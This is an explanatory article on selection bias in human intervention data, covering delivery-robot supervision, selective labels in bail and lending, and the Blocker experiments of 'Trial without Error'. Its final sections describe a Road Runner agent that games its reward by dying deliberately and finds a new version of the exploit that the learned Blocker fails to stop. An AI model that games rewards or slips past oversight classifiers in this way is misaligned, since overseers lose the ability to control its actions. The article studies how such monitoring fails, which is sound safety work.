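# Selection bias in human intervention data: which dangerous states get labelled and which do not

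## What do human interventions record, and what do they leave out?

Human intervention data are records made while a person supervises an automated system and can stop it or take control. Engineers collect them from robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and use them to teach a machine which situations are dangerous. The approach is particularly appealing in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, because the system ordinarily has to try a disastrous action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) proposed having a person block disastrous actions before they take effect and using the blocked attempts as training examples. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in a summary of that work, compared this person to the safety driver of a self-driving car, who takes control when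 an accident looks imminent.

Human intervention data suffer from selection bias, meaning that the way examples are collected favours some kinds over others. A danger gets labelled as one only if the machine ran into it, someone was watching, and that person saw it soon enough to act. Other dangers are either absent from the data or labelled "safe".

In an *intervention*, a human *supervisor* blocks a machine's action or takes control from it. A *hazard* is a situation, or an action in a situation, that is likely to lead to unacceptable harm unless something changes.

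### One hazard at a road crossing

Pavement delivery robots already work under this kind of supervision in public. Serve Robotics, a US company, has a fleet of over 2,000. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), remote supervisors monitor the robots by video and help when necessary, for example at intersections. The company expects its software to improve with more training data, including unusual cases from daily operation.

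Crossings are a hazard for delivery robots. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to the city transport company (ERR News, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that the signals for pedestrians and vehicles lined up from where the robot stood (El Cronista, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*).

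Suppose that a supervised robot had come to a crossing like this one on an earlier evening. Its log might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Second | State | Action the robot chose | Supervisor | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four metres from the kerb, signal red | Forward | Watches | 0 |
| 2 | Two metres from the kerb, signal red | Forward | Watches | 0 |
| 3 | At the kerb, signal red, bus approaching | Forward | Blocks, sends "stop" | 1 |
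| 4 | Standing at the kerb, signal red | Wait | Watches | 0 |

The *agent* is the part of the robot that chooses what to do. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's position and speed, the colour of the signal and the position of the bus. An *action* is what the agent chooses in that state, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, which may give either one fixed action or a set of probabilities. At second 3 the agent chooses "forward", but the supervisor sends "stop" to the wheels instead. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the supervisor sees each proposed action before it takes effect, and the agent also receives a penalty for proposing a bad one. The system then stores the state, the proposed action and a label, which is 1 if the action was blocked and 0 if it was not.

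The 1 in the third row records a judgement. Because the robot never entered the road, nobody will find out whether the bus would have hit it. Saunders and colleagues accept this by defining a catastrophic action as one that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances. The zeros at seconds 1, 2 and 4 have a weaker basis. The system wrote them because no intervention came, and nobody explicitly labelled those moments safe.

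How often a log contains rows like the third depends on where the policy takes the robot. The *visitation distribution* of a policy is how often an agent that follows it is in each state. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, compute it by averaging the probability of being in each state over the time steps of a run. If a robot spends 5 steps in every 1,000 at this crossing, the crossing has a weight of 0.005. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use a version that counts pairs of state and action and discounts later steps. Under either definition, the distribution is specific to one policy. If the robot is retrained and now usually takes another street, the weight on this crossing may fall to zero, although the crossing is as dangerous as before.

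### Two things to do with the log

Engineers can use past interventions to train a *veto model*, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that blocks dangerous actions in the supervisor's place. Saunders and colleagues call theirs a Blocker. Once it performs well on examples held back from its training, it takes over from the human and checks every action. Its most serious mistake is a *false negative*, a dangerous action that it lets through. Engineers can also train a Blocker while one agent is running and then use it with another. This saves a great deal of human time, but the second agent may have a quite different visitation distribution and may reach states that the first agent never did.

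The other use changes the agent itself. An *intervention-trained policy* is a decision rule that learns from when people stepped in, what they did next, or both. Pronovost and colleagues use only emergency stops. Each step earns a reward of −1 if the supervisor stopped the agent there and 0 if not, and the policy learns to minimize stops while staying close to the initial policy. Spencer and colleagues also have the agent imitate the supervisor's recovery, such as the steering that brings a skidding car back onto the track. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning to train robots to navigate safely and follow a person.

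### Three conditions for a label

The first condition is that the agent reached the hazard. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate blocking with a small grid in which some squares are lava pits. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the human stops the move, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a large negative reward. The human judges only the states the agent encounters, which Abel and colleagues count as an advantage because nobody has to list the bad moves in advance or know the whole environment. But a pit in a corner the agent never approaches gets no label. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be a tram crossing two streets outside its delivery area. If the company extends the area to include the crossing, the robot will reach the tracks with nothing in the log about trams.

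Interventions also keep agents away from hazards. Pronovost and colleagues' emergency stop ends the run, and Spencer and colleagues treat the state where the expert takes over as the end of the learner's episode. A supervisor who always halts the robot at the kerb never sees what it does if the signal changes while it is halfway across the road. Supervisors who catch trouble earlier therefore leave less data about its later stages in the log.

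Second, the supervisor has to be watching. The scheme in *Trial without Error* requires the person to watch constantly. Commercial operators have a strong reason to relax this requirement, because labour is a large part of their costs. Serve Robotics says its robots can drive in certain environments without a remote supervisor overseeing their movement, which lets one supervisor cover several deliveries at once. While the supervisor guides one robot around roadworks, another may cross an empty road on red without anyone seeing it. Spencer and colleagues argue that letting people choose when to step in makes staying alert less of a burden than methods that keep asking them for input, but does not remove the burden.

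The third condition, recognising the danger early enough to act, can fail even when the supervisor is watching the screen. A supervisor in a game or a simulation can sometimes inspect an action before the system carries it out, but this is seldom practical with a physical robot. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, assumes that people must decide before they see the robot's action, using a mental model of what the robot will do. Its running example is a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The supervisor steps in if they expect the robot to keep going, but not if they expect it to slow down. At the Tallinn crossing, a supervisor who assumed the robot could read a traffic light would have had no reason to intervene until the robot was already in the road.

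Saunders and colleagues note that the environment must move slowly enough for a human to intervene, which rules out intrinsically fast tasks. They also separate "locally avoidable" dangers, which an agent can still avoid just before the harm, from those where the decisive error came much earlier. A stop command is enough for a robot about to roll off a kerb, but not for one that runs out of battery halfway across a wide road. The second robot made its mistake when it set out from the near pavement with too little charge, and nothing on the video looked wrong at that point. The supervisor may well intervene when it stalls, but that labels the stall 1 and leaves the decision to set out labelled 0.

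### A missing label and a wrong "safe" label

These failures produce either missing labels or wrong ones. If the agent never reaches a hazard, the log has no row for it. If the agent reaches the hazard but the supervisor overlooks it or reacts too late, the log has a row wrongly labelled 0. An unwatched visit can produce either result, depending on whether the system records when someone is watching. If it does, engineers can leave out the unwatched steps, and the hazard's label is missing. If the system records only whether an intervention occurred, robot B's trip across the red light goes into the training set as an example of safe driving.

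Engineers have good reasons to keep the zeros, the steps where the supervisor did not intervene. A classifier needs examples of both safe and dangerous steps, and in most environments safe steps are far more common and take no extra effort to label while the supervisor is there. Spencer and colleagues also argue that the decision not to intervene is informative, because a supervisor who lets the robot continue has in effect judged its behaviour good enough. They contrast their approach with HG-DAgger, an earlier algorithm that learns only from the stretches where the human is in control. Dropping the other steps avoids wrong "safe" labels, but it also discards all the behaviour that the supervisor correctly approved by not intervening.

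Treating a lack of intervention as evidence of safety depends on an assumption that Spencer and colleagues make explicit. In their model, the expert has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind, does nothing while the robot stays inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves. If experts always did this, without looking away or reacting late, every 0 would match the expert's own standard, though the data would still omit hazards the robot never reached. In practice, they relax the assumption by labelling the first part of the robot's run before a takeover "good enough" and the last part "bad", with an adjustable fraction setting the split. If that fraction is one tenth, the last 2 seconds of a 20-second run count as bad. If the danger began 5 seconds before the takeover, 3 seconds of dangerous driving are labelled good enough. A large enough fraction would catch them, at the risk of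 labelling some harmless driving in other runs as bad.

Of the two defects, the wrong label is probably harder to find. Someone can compare the robot's log with a map and see that no robot has ever been to the tram crossing. But a false 0 looks exactly like a true one, so to find it someone has to watch the video again and judge it afresh. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. If supervisors regularly fail to notice a hazard, each uneventful visit adds another 0, and the evidence that the state is safe appears to grow. How far either defect distorts what a model learns depends on the probabilities that the robot reaches a dangerous state, that a supervisor is watching, and that the supervisor recognises the danger. These combine in a fairly simple formula.

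### Two problems that look similar

A supervisor can step in at the right moment and then take the wrong action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a method for training robots from interventions, describes the human by two separate functions. A gating function gives the probability that the person intervenes, given the recent history, and a human policy gives the actions the person takes once in control. The selection problem comes from the gating function together with the visitation distribution. If a supervisor stops the robot at the kerb in time but then steers it into a lamp post, the label is correct even though the correction is bad. This would not harm a veto model that learns only whether to block, but a policy that imitates the steering would learn to repeat the mistake.

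An agent can also learn badly from good data if its network is too small, its training is too short, or its cameras are too poor to tell a red signal from a lit billboard. One way to separate these failures from selection bias is to imagine someone correctly labelling every hazard in the delivery area. If a robot trained on those labels still drove through red lights, the gaps in the original log were not the main problem.

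An accident alone rarely shows which of these went wrong. El Cronista reports that Starship's chief operating officer said the Tallinn robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and a faulty sensor could cause a crash however complete the labels were. In March 2026 one of Serve's robots drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago, and the company told CBS News, for *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, that it had started an investigation. Perhaps no robot had approached a glass shelter from that angle before, or perhaps others had passed far too close and a supervisor had let them. A bad sensor or a badly trained network could have caused the same crash. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the logs of earlier trips past bus shelters, including a record of whether anyone had been watching.

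## How does the selection distort what a model learns?

The expected number of danger labels for a hazard is N × v × w × r, where N is the number of steps in the log, v is the share of those steps the agent spends at the hazard, w is the probability that a supervisor is watching at such a moment, and r is the probability that a supervisor who is watching recognises the danger in time to act. If v, w or r is zero, the hazard gets no danger labels, however long the log is.

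Each of these rates can depend on the hazard and on the policy. Supervisors who switch to a robot's video whenever it nears an intersection have a high w there and a low w on a quiet pavement, so an average over the whole log can be wrong for a particular place. If they watch 90% of all steps but only half of those at one crossing, w at that crossing is 0.5. A policy that drives faster lowers r because supervisors have less time to react, and retraining can change v.

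### Four hazards in one log

Suppose that a fleet of delivery robots logs 1,000,000 steps and that w is 0.9 at every hazard. To keep the arithmetic simple, each visit to a hazard lasts one step, and every such visit is dangerous. Hazard A is a busy road crossing. Hazard B is an underpass when it is flooded. Hazard C is a garage exit behind a hedge, where cars reverse out with almost no warning on the video. Hazard D is a tram crossing outside the delivery area. The numbers are invented:

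| Hazard | v | r | Visits | Danger labels | "Safe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy crossing | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 810 | 190 |
| B, flooded underpass | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 10 | about 8 | about 2 |
| C, garage exit | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9 | 991 |
| D, tram crossing | 0 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts every visit without an intervention, because this system stores a 0 whether or not anyone was watching. At the garage exit, nobody was watching on 100 of these 991 visits, and on the other 891 a supervisor watched and saw nothing wrong.

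A veto model usually outputs a probability of danger, and engineers choose a threshold above which it blocks the action. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training pushes that output towards the fraction of 1s among the labels for a state. The visit rate v cancels out of this fraction because more visits increase the 1s and 0s in proportion. So w and r determine the fraction, while N and v determine how much evidence there is about a hazard.

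The veto model's output settles near 0.81 for the busy crossing. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model blocks the robot and the 190 wrong labels do little harm. If the engineers had set the threshold at 0.9 to avoid false alarms, the wrong labels would have kept the model from blocking the robot.

At the garage exit, the output settles near 0.009, and the veto model lets the robot through. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 would catch this hazard, but supervisors also stop robots needlessly. If they do so on 1% of the harmless steps they watch, those steps also get an output of 0.009, and the veto model would block nearly everything. Collecting ten times as much data would give 90 danger labels and 9,910 "safe" ones, so the output would stay at 0.009.

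The flooded underpass has the same expected fraction as the busy crossing, but it is based on only ten rows. If visits are independent, the number of danger labels will usually fall between 3 and 14. In a log of 100,000 steps, the expected number is 0.8, and there is a 44% chance of getting none. Even in the full log, these are only ten rows in a million, so a network can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Whether it does depends mostly on how much a flooded underpass looks like other hazards the network has learned to block.

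The network has no data to fit for the tram crossing. It still outputs a number, as it does for any input, but the number depends on which familiar states the tracks resemble. If they resemble the busy crossing, the veto model may block correctly by luck. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes the same point about groups of people whose outcomes nobody observes, where a model can only extrapolate and may be wrong.

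Testing on held-back examples would reveal little of this distortion, because it measures how well a model reproduces the supervisors' labels, including their mistakes. A veto model that blocks every visit to the busy crossing and nothing at the other hazards would catch 810 of the roughly 827 steps labelled dangerous (98%), but only 1,000 of the 2,010 dangerous steps the robots encountered (about half). Saunders and colleagues used a held-back test of this kind before their Blocker took over in Atari games. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) similarly warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that, for bail and credit algorithms, accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be overstated exactly where it matters most.

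### Reweighting the log

Engineers who know that a deployed robot will follow different routes can try to correct for this by weighting each row by the deployed policy's visit rate for that state divided by the training policy's visit rate. If a new policy takes robots through the flooded underpass on 0.001 of its steps instead of 0.00001, each row from the underpass gets a weight of 100. If the busy crossing becomes half as common, each of its rows gets a weight of 0.5. On average, the weighted log then has the same mix of states as deployment, so a model trained on it minimizes error over the states the robot will visit.

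This requires *overlap*, meaning every state the deployed policy can reach must have had some chance of appearing in the training log. The tram crossing had no chance of appearing, so its weight would be a positive number divided by zero, which is undefined. The software may not report an error, because the log has no row to attach the weight to and the weighted average leaves the tram crossing out.

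The flooded underpass does have overlap, but the correction is noisy. Ten rows represent 1,000, so one extra visit during training changes the weighted total by 100. With an expected count of 10, chance variation is typically about 3 either way, or roughly a third. For the busy crossing, with 1,000 expected visits, it is about 3%. The weighting also counts each careless label at the underpass 100 times.

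Reweighting states by how often the deployed robot visits them does not change the fraction of danger labels at the garage exit. If the robot passes the exit ten times as often, the 9 danger labels count as 90 and the 991 "safe" labels as 9,910, so the fraction is still 0.9%.

A related method, *inverse probability weighting*, corrects for how likely a case was to get a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues write the weight as 1 divided by that probability. This could help when supervisors watch some places more than others. If they watch 90% of steps at crossings and 30% on quiet pavements, and engineers keep only the watched steps, then weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.3 restore the true proportions. In principle, weights could also correct for supervisors failing to recognise danger. A danger label at the garage exit would get a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.01), about 111, which turns 9 labels into 1,000,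 the true number of dangerous visits. But engineers can't estimate r = 0.01 from the log without already knowing which zeros are wrong. Methods for finding unlabelled danger among the zeros need a further assumption about how supervisors miss it.

### Missing at random, and not at random

Statisticians call labels *missing at random* if, among cases with the same recorded attributes, whether a label is present is unrelated to what it would be. Despite the name, the gaps may be very uneven. For example, supervisors may watch far less after midnight, when the streets are also more dangerous. As long as the log records the time, engineers can compare night steps with other night steps.

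Labels are *missing not at random* if, among steps with the same recorded attributes, the chance of being labelled still depends on what the label would be. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) explains that this commonly happens when the decision-maker used information that is not in the data. For example, a supervisor might hear from a colleague that a street is full of schoolchildren and switch to watching the robot there. The watched steps in that street are then more dangerous than unwatched steps that look identical in the log, and no weighting based on the log can remove the difference.

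The usual corrections need overlap as well as labels that are missing at random, because without overlap even those labels can be impossible to correct. Liu and colleagues, who study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, obtain a single answer when both conditions hold. With no restriction on which outcomes go missing, they obtain only a range of answers consistent with the data. The same reasoning applies to a crossing that is dangerous only some of the time. Suppose a robot visited it 1,000 times, and supervisors watched 900 of the visits and correctly marked 300 as dangerous. If labels are missing at random, the best estimate is that a third of visits are dangerous. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 30% (if no unwatched visit was dangerous) to 40% (if all of them were). For the tram crossing, the range is 0 to 100%.

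The garage exit does not quite fit either description, because its labels are wrong rather than missing. Engineers could delete all the zeros and treat those steps as unlabelled. But a step would then have a label only if somebody had judged it dangerous, so the labels would be far from missing at random.

### Bail, loans and selective labels

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem called *selective labels*. A judge learns whether a defendant commits another offence only if the defendant is out on bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. In both cases, a past decision determines which outcomes are in the data.

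De-Arteaga and colleagues express the distortion as a difference between two probabilities. A bail model should estimate P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y for a person with attributes X. A model trained on released defendants instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the judge released the person. If judges have some skill at spotting risk, released defendants are safer than detained defendants with the same recorded attributes, and the model will underestimate the danger of releasing the detained defendants.

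They also argue that standard corrections often fail here even if the data contain everything the judge knew. The corrections need overlap (also called positivity), which means that every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled. Because the judge decides by predicting the outcome, the cases that are easiest for a judge to predict as dangerous never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to give extra weight to.

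They propose trusting human decisions where people agree. If a model of past decisions gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting an outcome label, they fill in the label that the human decision implies. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days, and it was known only for calls that staff had chosen to investigate. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff confidently dismissed few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that the calls staff screened out were harmless. A model trained only on investigated calls failed to generalize to the screened-out calls, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the failure.

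Applied to robot supervision, this remedy would label states "safe" wherever supervisors consistently did nothing. That is sensible on an empty pavement, but it would be dangerous at the garage exit, where supervisors did nothing on 99% of the visits they watched. De-Arteaga and colleagues explicitly assume that consistent experts are right, and they leave shared misconceptions to future work.

Chen and colleagues instead use disagreement between judges. If courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's releases provide outcomes that would be unobserved under a strict judge. Suppose the strict judge releases 50 of every 100 defendants, of whom 10 reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 19 reoffend. The 30 extra releases add 9 reoffenders, which suggests a reoffending rate of 30% for defendants in general. This estimate assumes that the extra 30 are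 representative of all defendants, including those whom neither judge would release. Chen and colleagues consider the formal version of this assumption too strong, and also derive bounds for when it fails.

Rotating supervisors at random could expose some of the wrong labels at the garage exit in a similar way. If one supervisor in fifty knows about reversing cars and stops the robot half the time, while the others never do, the average r is still 0.01, but all nine danger labels come from that person's shifts. An engineer who sorted the log by supervisor would have good reason to investigate. Sorting would not expose the wrong labels if every supervisor missed the hazard equally often.

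### Retraining on what got through

Selective labels can do more damage when a model's own decisions select the next round of training data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, recast here as lending. Of the loan applicants, 90% belong to one group and 10% to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. The model gives the smaller group a score of θ and the larger group −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more.

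If the lender had everyone's repayment records, the best θ would be 0, and it would accept all applicants. But if it starts with any positive θ, it rejects the larger group and sees only the smaller group repay. Retraining on those records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, all of them creditworthy, and the data it collects later can't correct the error. The population never changes in this example, so the selection alone causes the failure. The model is deliberately crude, and a richer one might avoid this failure.

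Valdrighi and colleagues then simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 observations per round, in which the lender's decisions also changed people's credit scores. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly improved on training with accepted applicants only. A "doubly robust" estimator, a standard correction that combines predicted labels with inverse probability weights, diverged. The researchers suspect that the fixed acceptance threshold violates the estimator's assumptions. A fixed threshold does violate one of them, overlap, because each applicant's chance of acceptance is either 0 or 1.

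The paper's own method came closest to a model with access to every label. For each rejected applicant, it assumes a range of repayment probabilities based on similar accepted applicants, and trains against the worst case in that range. Setting the range requires a limit on how fast the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. Under a fixed threshold, data on accepted applicants alone are not enough to determine this limit. The main experiments assume that the lender knows it, although errors of up to 50% in the assumed value made little difference to the results.

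A veto model that retrains on its own logs could have the same problem. If it blocks a harmless shortcut, robots stop taking the shortcut, so later logs contain no evidence that it was safe. Failing to block a hazard should be easier to correct, because robots keep entering it. But once the veto model has replaced the supervisors, w is zero, so new danger labels have to come from another source, such as accident reports.

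One remedy in lending is to accept some doubtful applicants in order to learn from them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when this is worthwhile in a simplified case where applicants are indistinguishable. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. The lender may eventually start rejecting applicants, and from then on it learns nothing more. If the lender cares only about long-run average profit, the best policy keeps some chance of accepting, whatever the evidence so far.

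### Where the comparison with interventions breaks down

A lender could restore overlap by accepting some applicants at random, because the most it risks on each loan is roughly the money it lent. A robot company cannot reasonably do the same for the most serious hazards, at least outside a simulator. It would have to let some robots move in front of a bus, for example, to check whether supervisors are right to stop them.

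Another difference is that a loan's label records whether the borrower repaid, whereas a 1 in an intervention log means a human judged that intervention was needed, and a 0 is the default when nobody intervenes. Selective labels in lending are therefore mainly a missing-data problem. Intervention logs also contain many dangerous states wrongly labelled "safe", which corrections for missing data do not address.

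A bank has an application form from everyone it turned down, and Valdrighi and colleagues use these forms to measure how far each rejected applicant is from the accepted ones. The robot company has no such record of the tram crossing, so it lacks the state as well as the label.

### Hazards that no agent has met

A log with no visits to the tram crossing can still be used to estimate an upper limit on how often the robots go there. If the chance of a visit is q at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of no visit in N steps is (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives a q of about 3/N. So after N steps without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, which is known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no visits in N steps would be less than 5%.

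For a million steps the bound is 3 visits per million, but a fleet of 2,000 robots that each take one step per second for ten hours a day makes 72 million steps daily. At that bound, the fleet could visit the tram crossing up to 216 times a day.

The bound also holds only for the policy and conditions that produced the log. If the company retrains the robots or extends the delivery area, the old count of zero no longer bounds the new rate. The steps are probably not independent either, because those within one trip are closely related. If the million steps came from 1,000 trips, and a robot reaches the tracks only by taking a wrong turn at the start, the relevant bound is 3 visits per 1,000 trips.

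Someone must also notice the event, so an engineer who counts interventions rather than visits can bound only v × w × r. For a hazard as hard to recognise as the garage exit, w × r is 0.009. A million steps without an intervention would be compatible with a visit rate of about 0.00033, or some 330 dangerous visits in those steps.

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often an agent reaches an unseen hazard, but it doesn't identify the right action there. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove how badly an agent can do without that information. In their construction, an agent follows its own policy and may ask an expert for the right action in any state it reaches. Each run has two steps and starts at one of many separate junctions, where one move leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent is told which end states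 are good but not which move leads to them, and it never observes the rewards it collects. At each rare junction, a hidden fair coin toss determines the right move.

The agent learns a junction's bit from one visit, even without asking the expert, because it sees where its move led. At a junction it has never visited, the odds remain exactly 50/50, whatever it has learned elsewhere. With X rare junctions that each have probability q of being the starting point, the expected loss after n runs is at least (Xq/2) × (1 − q)^n. The factor (1 − q)^n also appears in the rule of three.

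Viano and colleagues set q at 4ε/X, where ε, the acceptable average loss, is at most 1/4. They show that any learning method needs at least X/(8ε) runs for some arrangement of the bits. With 1,000 rare junctions and an acceptable loss of 1%, that is 12,500 runs, although the rare junctions together account for only 4% of starts.

The theorem covers agents that start out knowing only the reward function, and the junctions in it are deliberately unrelated. Real crossings have much in common, and a robot that has learned about trams in one street may recognise them in another. Viano and colleagues also give an algorithm that does better if the agent starts with a small set of candidate *value functions* that includes the expert's. A value function gives the expected future reward of each action. This doesn't help in the junction example, because the set would need a different function for every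 arrangement of the bits.

In another respect, the construction makes learning easier than an intervention log does. The agent needs only one visit to resolve the uncertainty, whereas a visit to the garage exit produces a danger label with probability 0.009, or about once in 111 visits.

Another theorem in the same paper covers learners that have only recordings of the expert and can neither explore nor ask the expert questions. In some environments, the number of recordings they need again grows in proportion to X/ε, even if they have narrowed the expert's value function down to two candidates. Viano and colleagues note that their interactive algorithm succeeds in those environments by asking the expert one question about a state the expert never reaches.

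## Why did a learned veto model miss some hazards and catch others?

Training a veto model on a supervisor's decisions goes back to *Trial without Error*, in which Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games. Their veto model, the Blocker, stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, an early version let thousands through, and a better version still let some through.

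Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the catastrophe was letting the paddle come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at aliens from behind defensive barriers, it was hitting the barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird that collects birdseed, it was letting the bird die on the first level. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

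Saunders or his co-author Sastry watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours while a new agent learned to play, and blocked its catastrophic actions. They then paused the game and trained the Blocker, a small image-recognition network. The Blocker then supervised the agent without a human for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The researchers tried to choose a blocking threshold that would produce no false negatives. They describe starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. The final threshold therefore depends partly on how much needless blocking the agent can undergo and still learn.

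The system also has to replace whatever it blocks. In Pong it always sent "up", and in Space Invaders it sent the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, so one action would still go through even if all of them were deadly.

### Success with simple hazards

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training, including agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

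The Pong hazard is very easy to learn. It depends on how far the paddle is from the zone and whether the agent chooses "down". A new agent also runs into it often, about once every 166 frames during the oversight phase, so the overseer produced 120 danger labels in one session. An agent can only enter the zone from above by pressing "down", and the Blocker's training data contains many examples of this. An agent with quite different habits might reach the hazard more or less often, but the hazard would look almost the same.

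*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, a co-author of the study, includes a draft page on what the Blocker had learned. The researchers ran it on every frame of one game and plotted its output against the paddle's distance from the zone. The training data had no frames at distances below 20, presumably because the overseer always stopped the paddle before it got there. The Blocker still blocked every "down" action at those distances, although with less confidence. It also blocked most "up" actions there, which was pointless because "up" leads away from the zone. The network seems to have learned something like "low is dangerous". That rule happens to work for "down" actions at distances missing from the training data because the danger in Pong lies in one direction.

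Space Invaders has three barriers, and the agent starts on the left. When the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent received a penalty and learned to stay to the left of that barrier. For many episodes it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to do so would have taken about 70 hours of labelling, so they alternated between starting the agent on the left, in the centre and on the right, and returned to the normal start after the oversight phase.

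The interventions created the gap in coverage by teaching the agent to avoid the rest of the screen. The researchers could fill the gap because they could see all three barriers, but a robot company that does not know about a tram crossing would not know to start a robot there.

### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by letting the bird die at a precise moment. The game then repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Agents often discover this trick, known as the "Score Exploit". The Blocker was supposed to prevent it by blocking every death on the first level.

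The early Blocker kept the death rate very low for most of training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. On video, the researchers saw the agent run along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker still stopped the usual version of the exploit but did not block this one.

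The researchers then looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker:

| Road Runner agent | Average deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

Correcting the labels reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, but the remaining rate would still mean 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

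### Unfamiliar position or wrong labels?

Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed at the top of the screen because that area looks different from other positions. If so, this was a failure of coverage, and the top right corner in Road Runner was like the tram crossing. But the researchers repaired the Blocker by changing some of the labels on the same 20,000 frames, which added no coverage. If none of those frames showed danger near the top of the screen, the corrections must have improved the Blocker's predictions there without any examples of that danger to train on.

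Labelling mistakes elsewhere on the screen may have blurred the line between a safe and a deadly distance from the coyote, and correcting them may have produced a clearer rule that also held at the top. Alternatively, some frames may have shown the coyote closing in near the top but been wrongly labelled "safe". The early Blocker would then have had examples of the danger but learned to treat them as safe. It is also possible that the next agent never found the exploit, since agents explore at random. The paper does not report whether the retrained Blocker would have stopped the original trick.

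A few wrong labels could plausibly have done a lot of damage, because the researchers gave the dangerous frames as a group the same weight in training as the safe ones. If 200 (an invented number) of the 20,000 frames were dangerous, each would count as much as 99 safe frames. Mislabelling one of them as safe would remove one of the few heavily weighted examples, and mislabelling a harmless frame as dangerous would add a false one with about 99 times the weight of a safe frame.

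Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so nobody can have looked carefully at all of them. According to the appendix, the researchers reviewed episodes and looked for individual frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the label. This works well for finding isolated mistakes, because a network trained on the other labels will tend to predict the correct label for those frames. It would probably not find a danger that the overseer missed nearly every time, like the garage exit, because the Blocker would have learned to predict the wrong labels. The researchers cleaned the Space Invaders labels in the same way, so the perfect result in that game also came after corrections.

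An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four Blockers, one for each combination of old or corrected labels, with or without extra frames from the top right corner. Several new agents would then train against each Blocker. Without such a test, the Road Runner result is good evidence that a Blocker can have errors a reward-seeking agent will find, but much weaker evidence that missing coverage caused those errors.

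### How an agent finds the errors

The early Blocker stayed fixed during those 16 million frames while the agent kept learning. The agent occasionally tried a new way of dying at random. If the Blocker stopped the attempt, the agent received a penalty and became less likely to try it again. If the attempt got through and earned extra points, the agent became more likely to repeat it. Over millions of frames, this process selects the actions that the Blocker misjudges, even if the agent doesn't know that a Blocker exists. Saunders and colleagues describe it as a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes.

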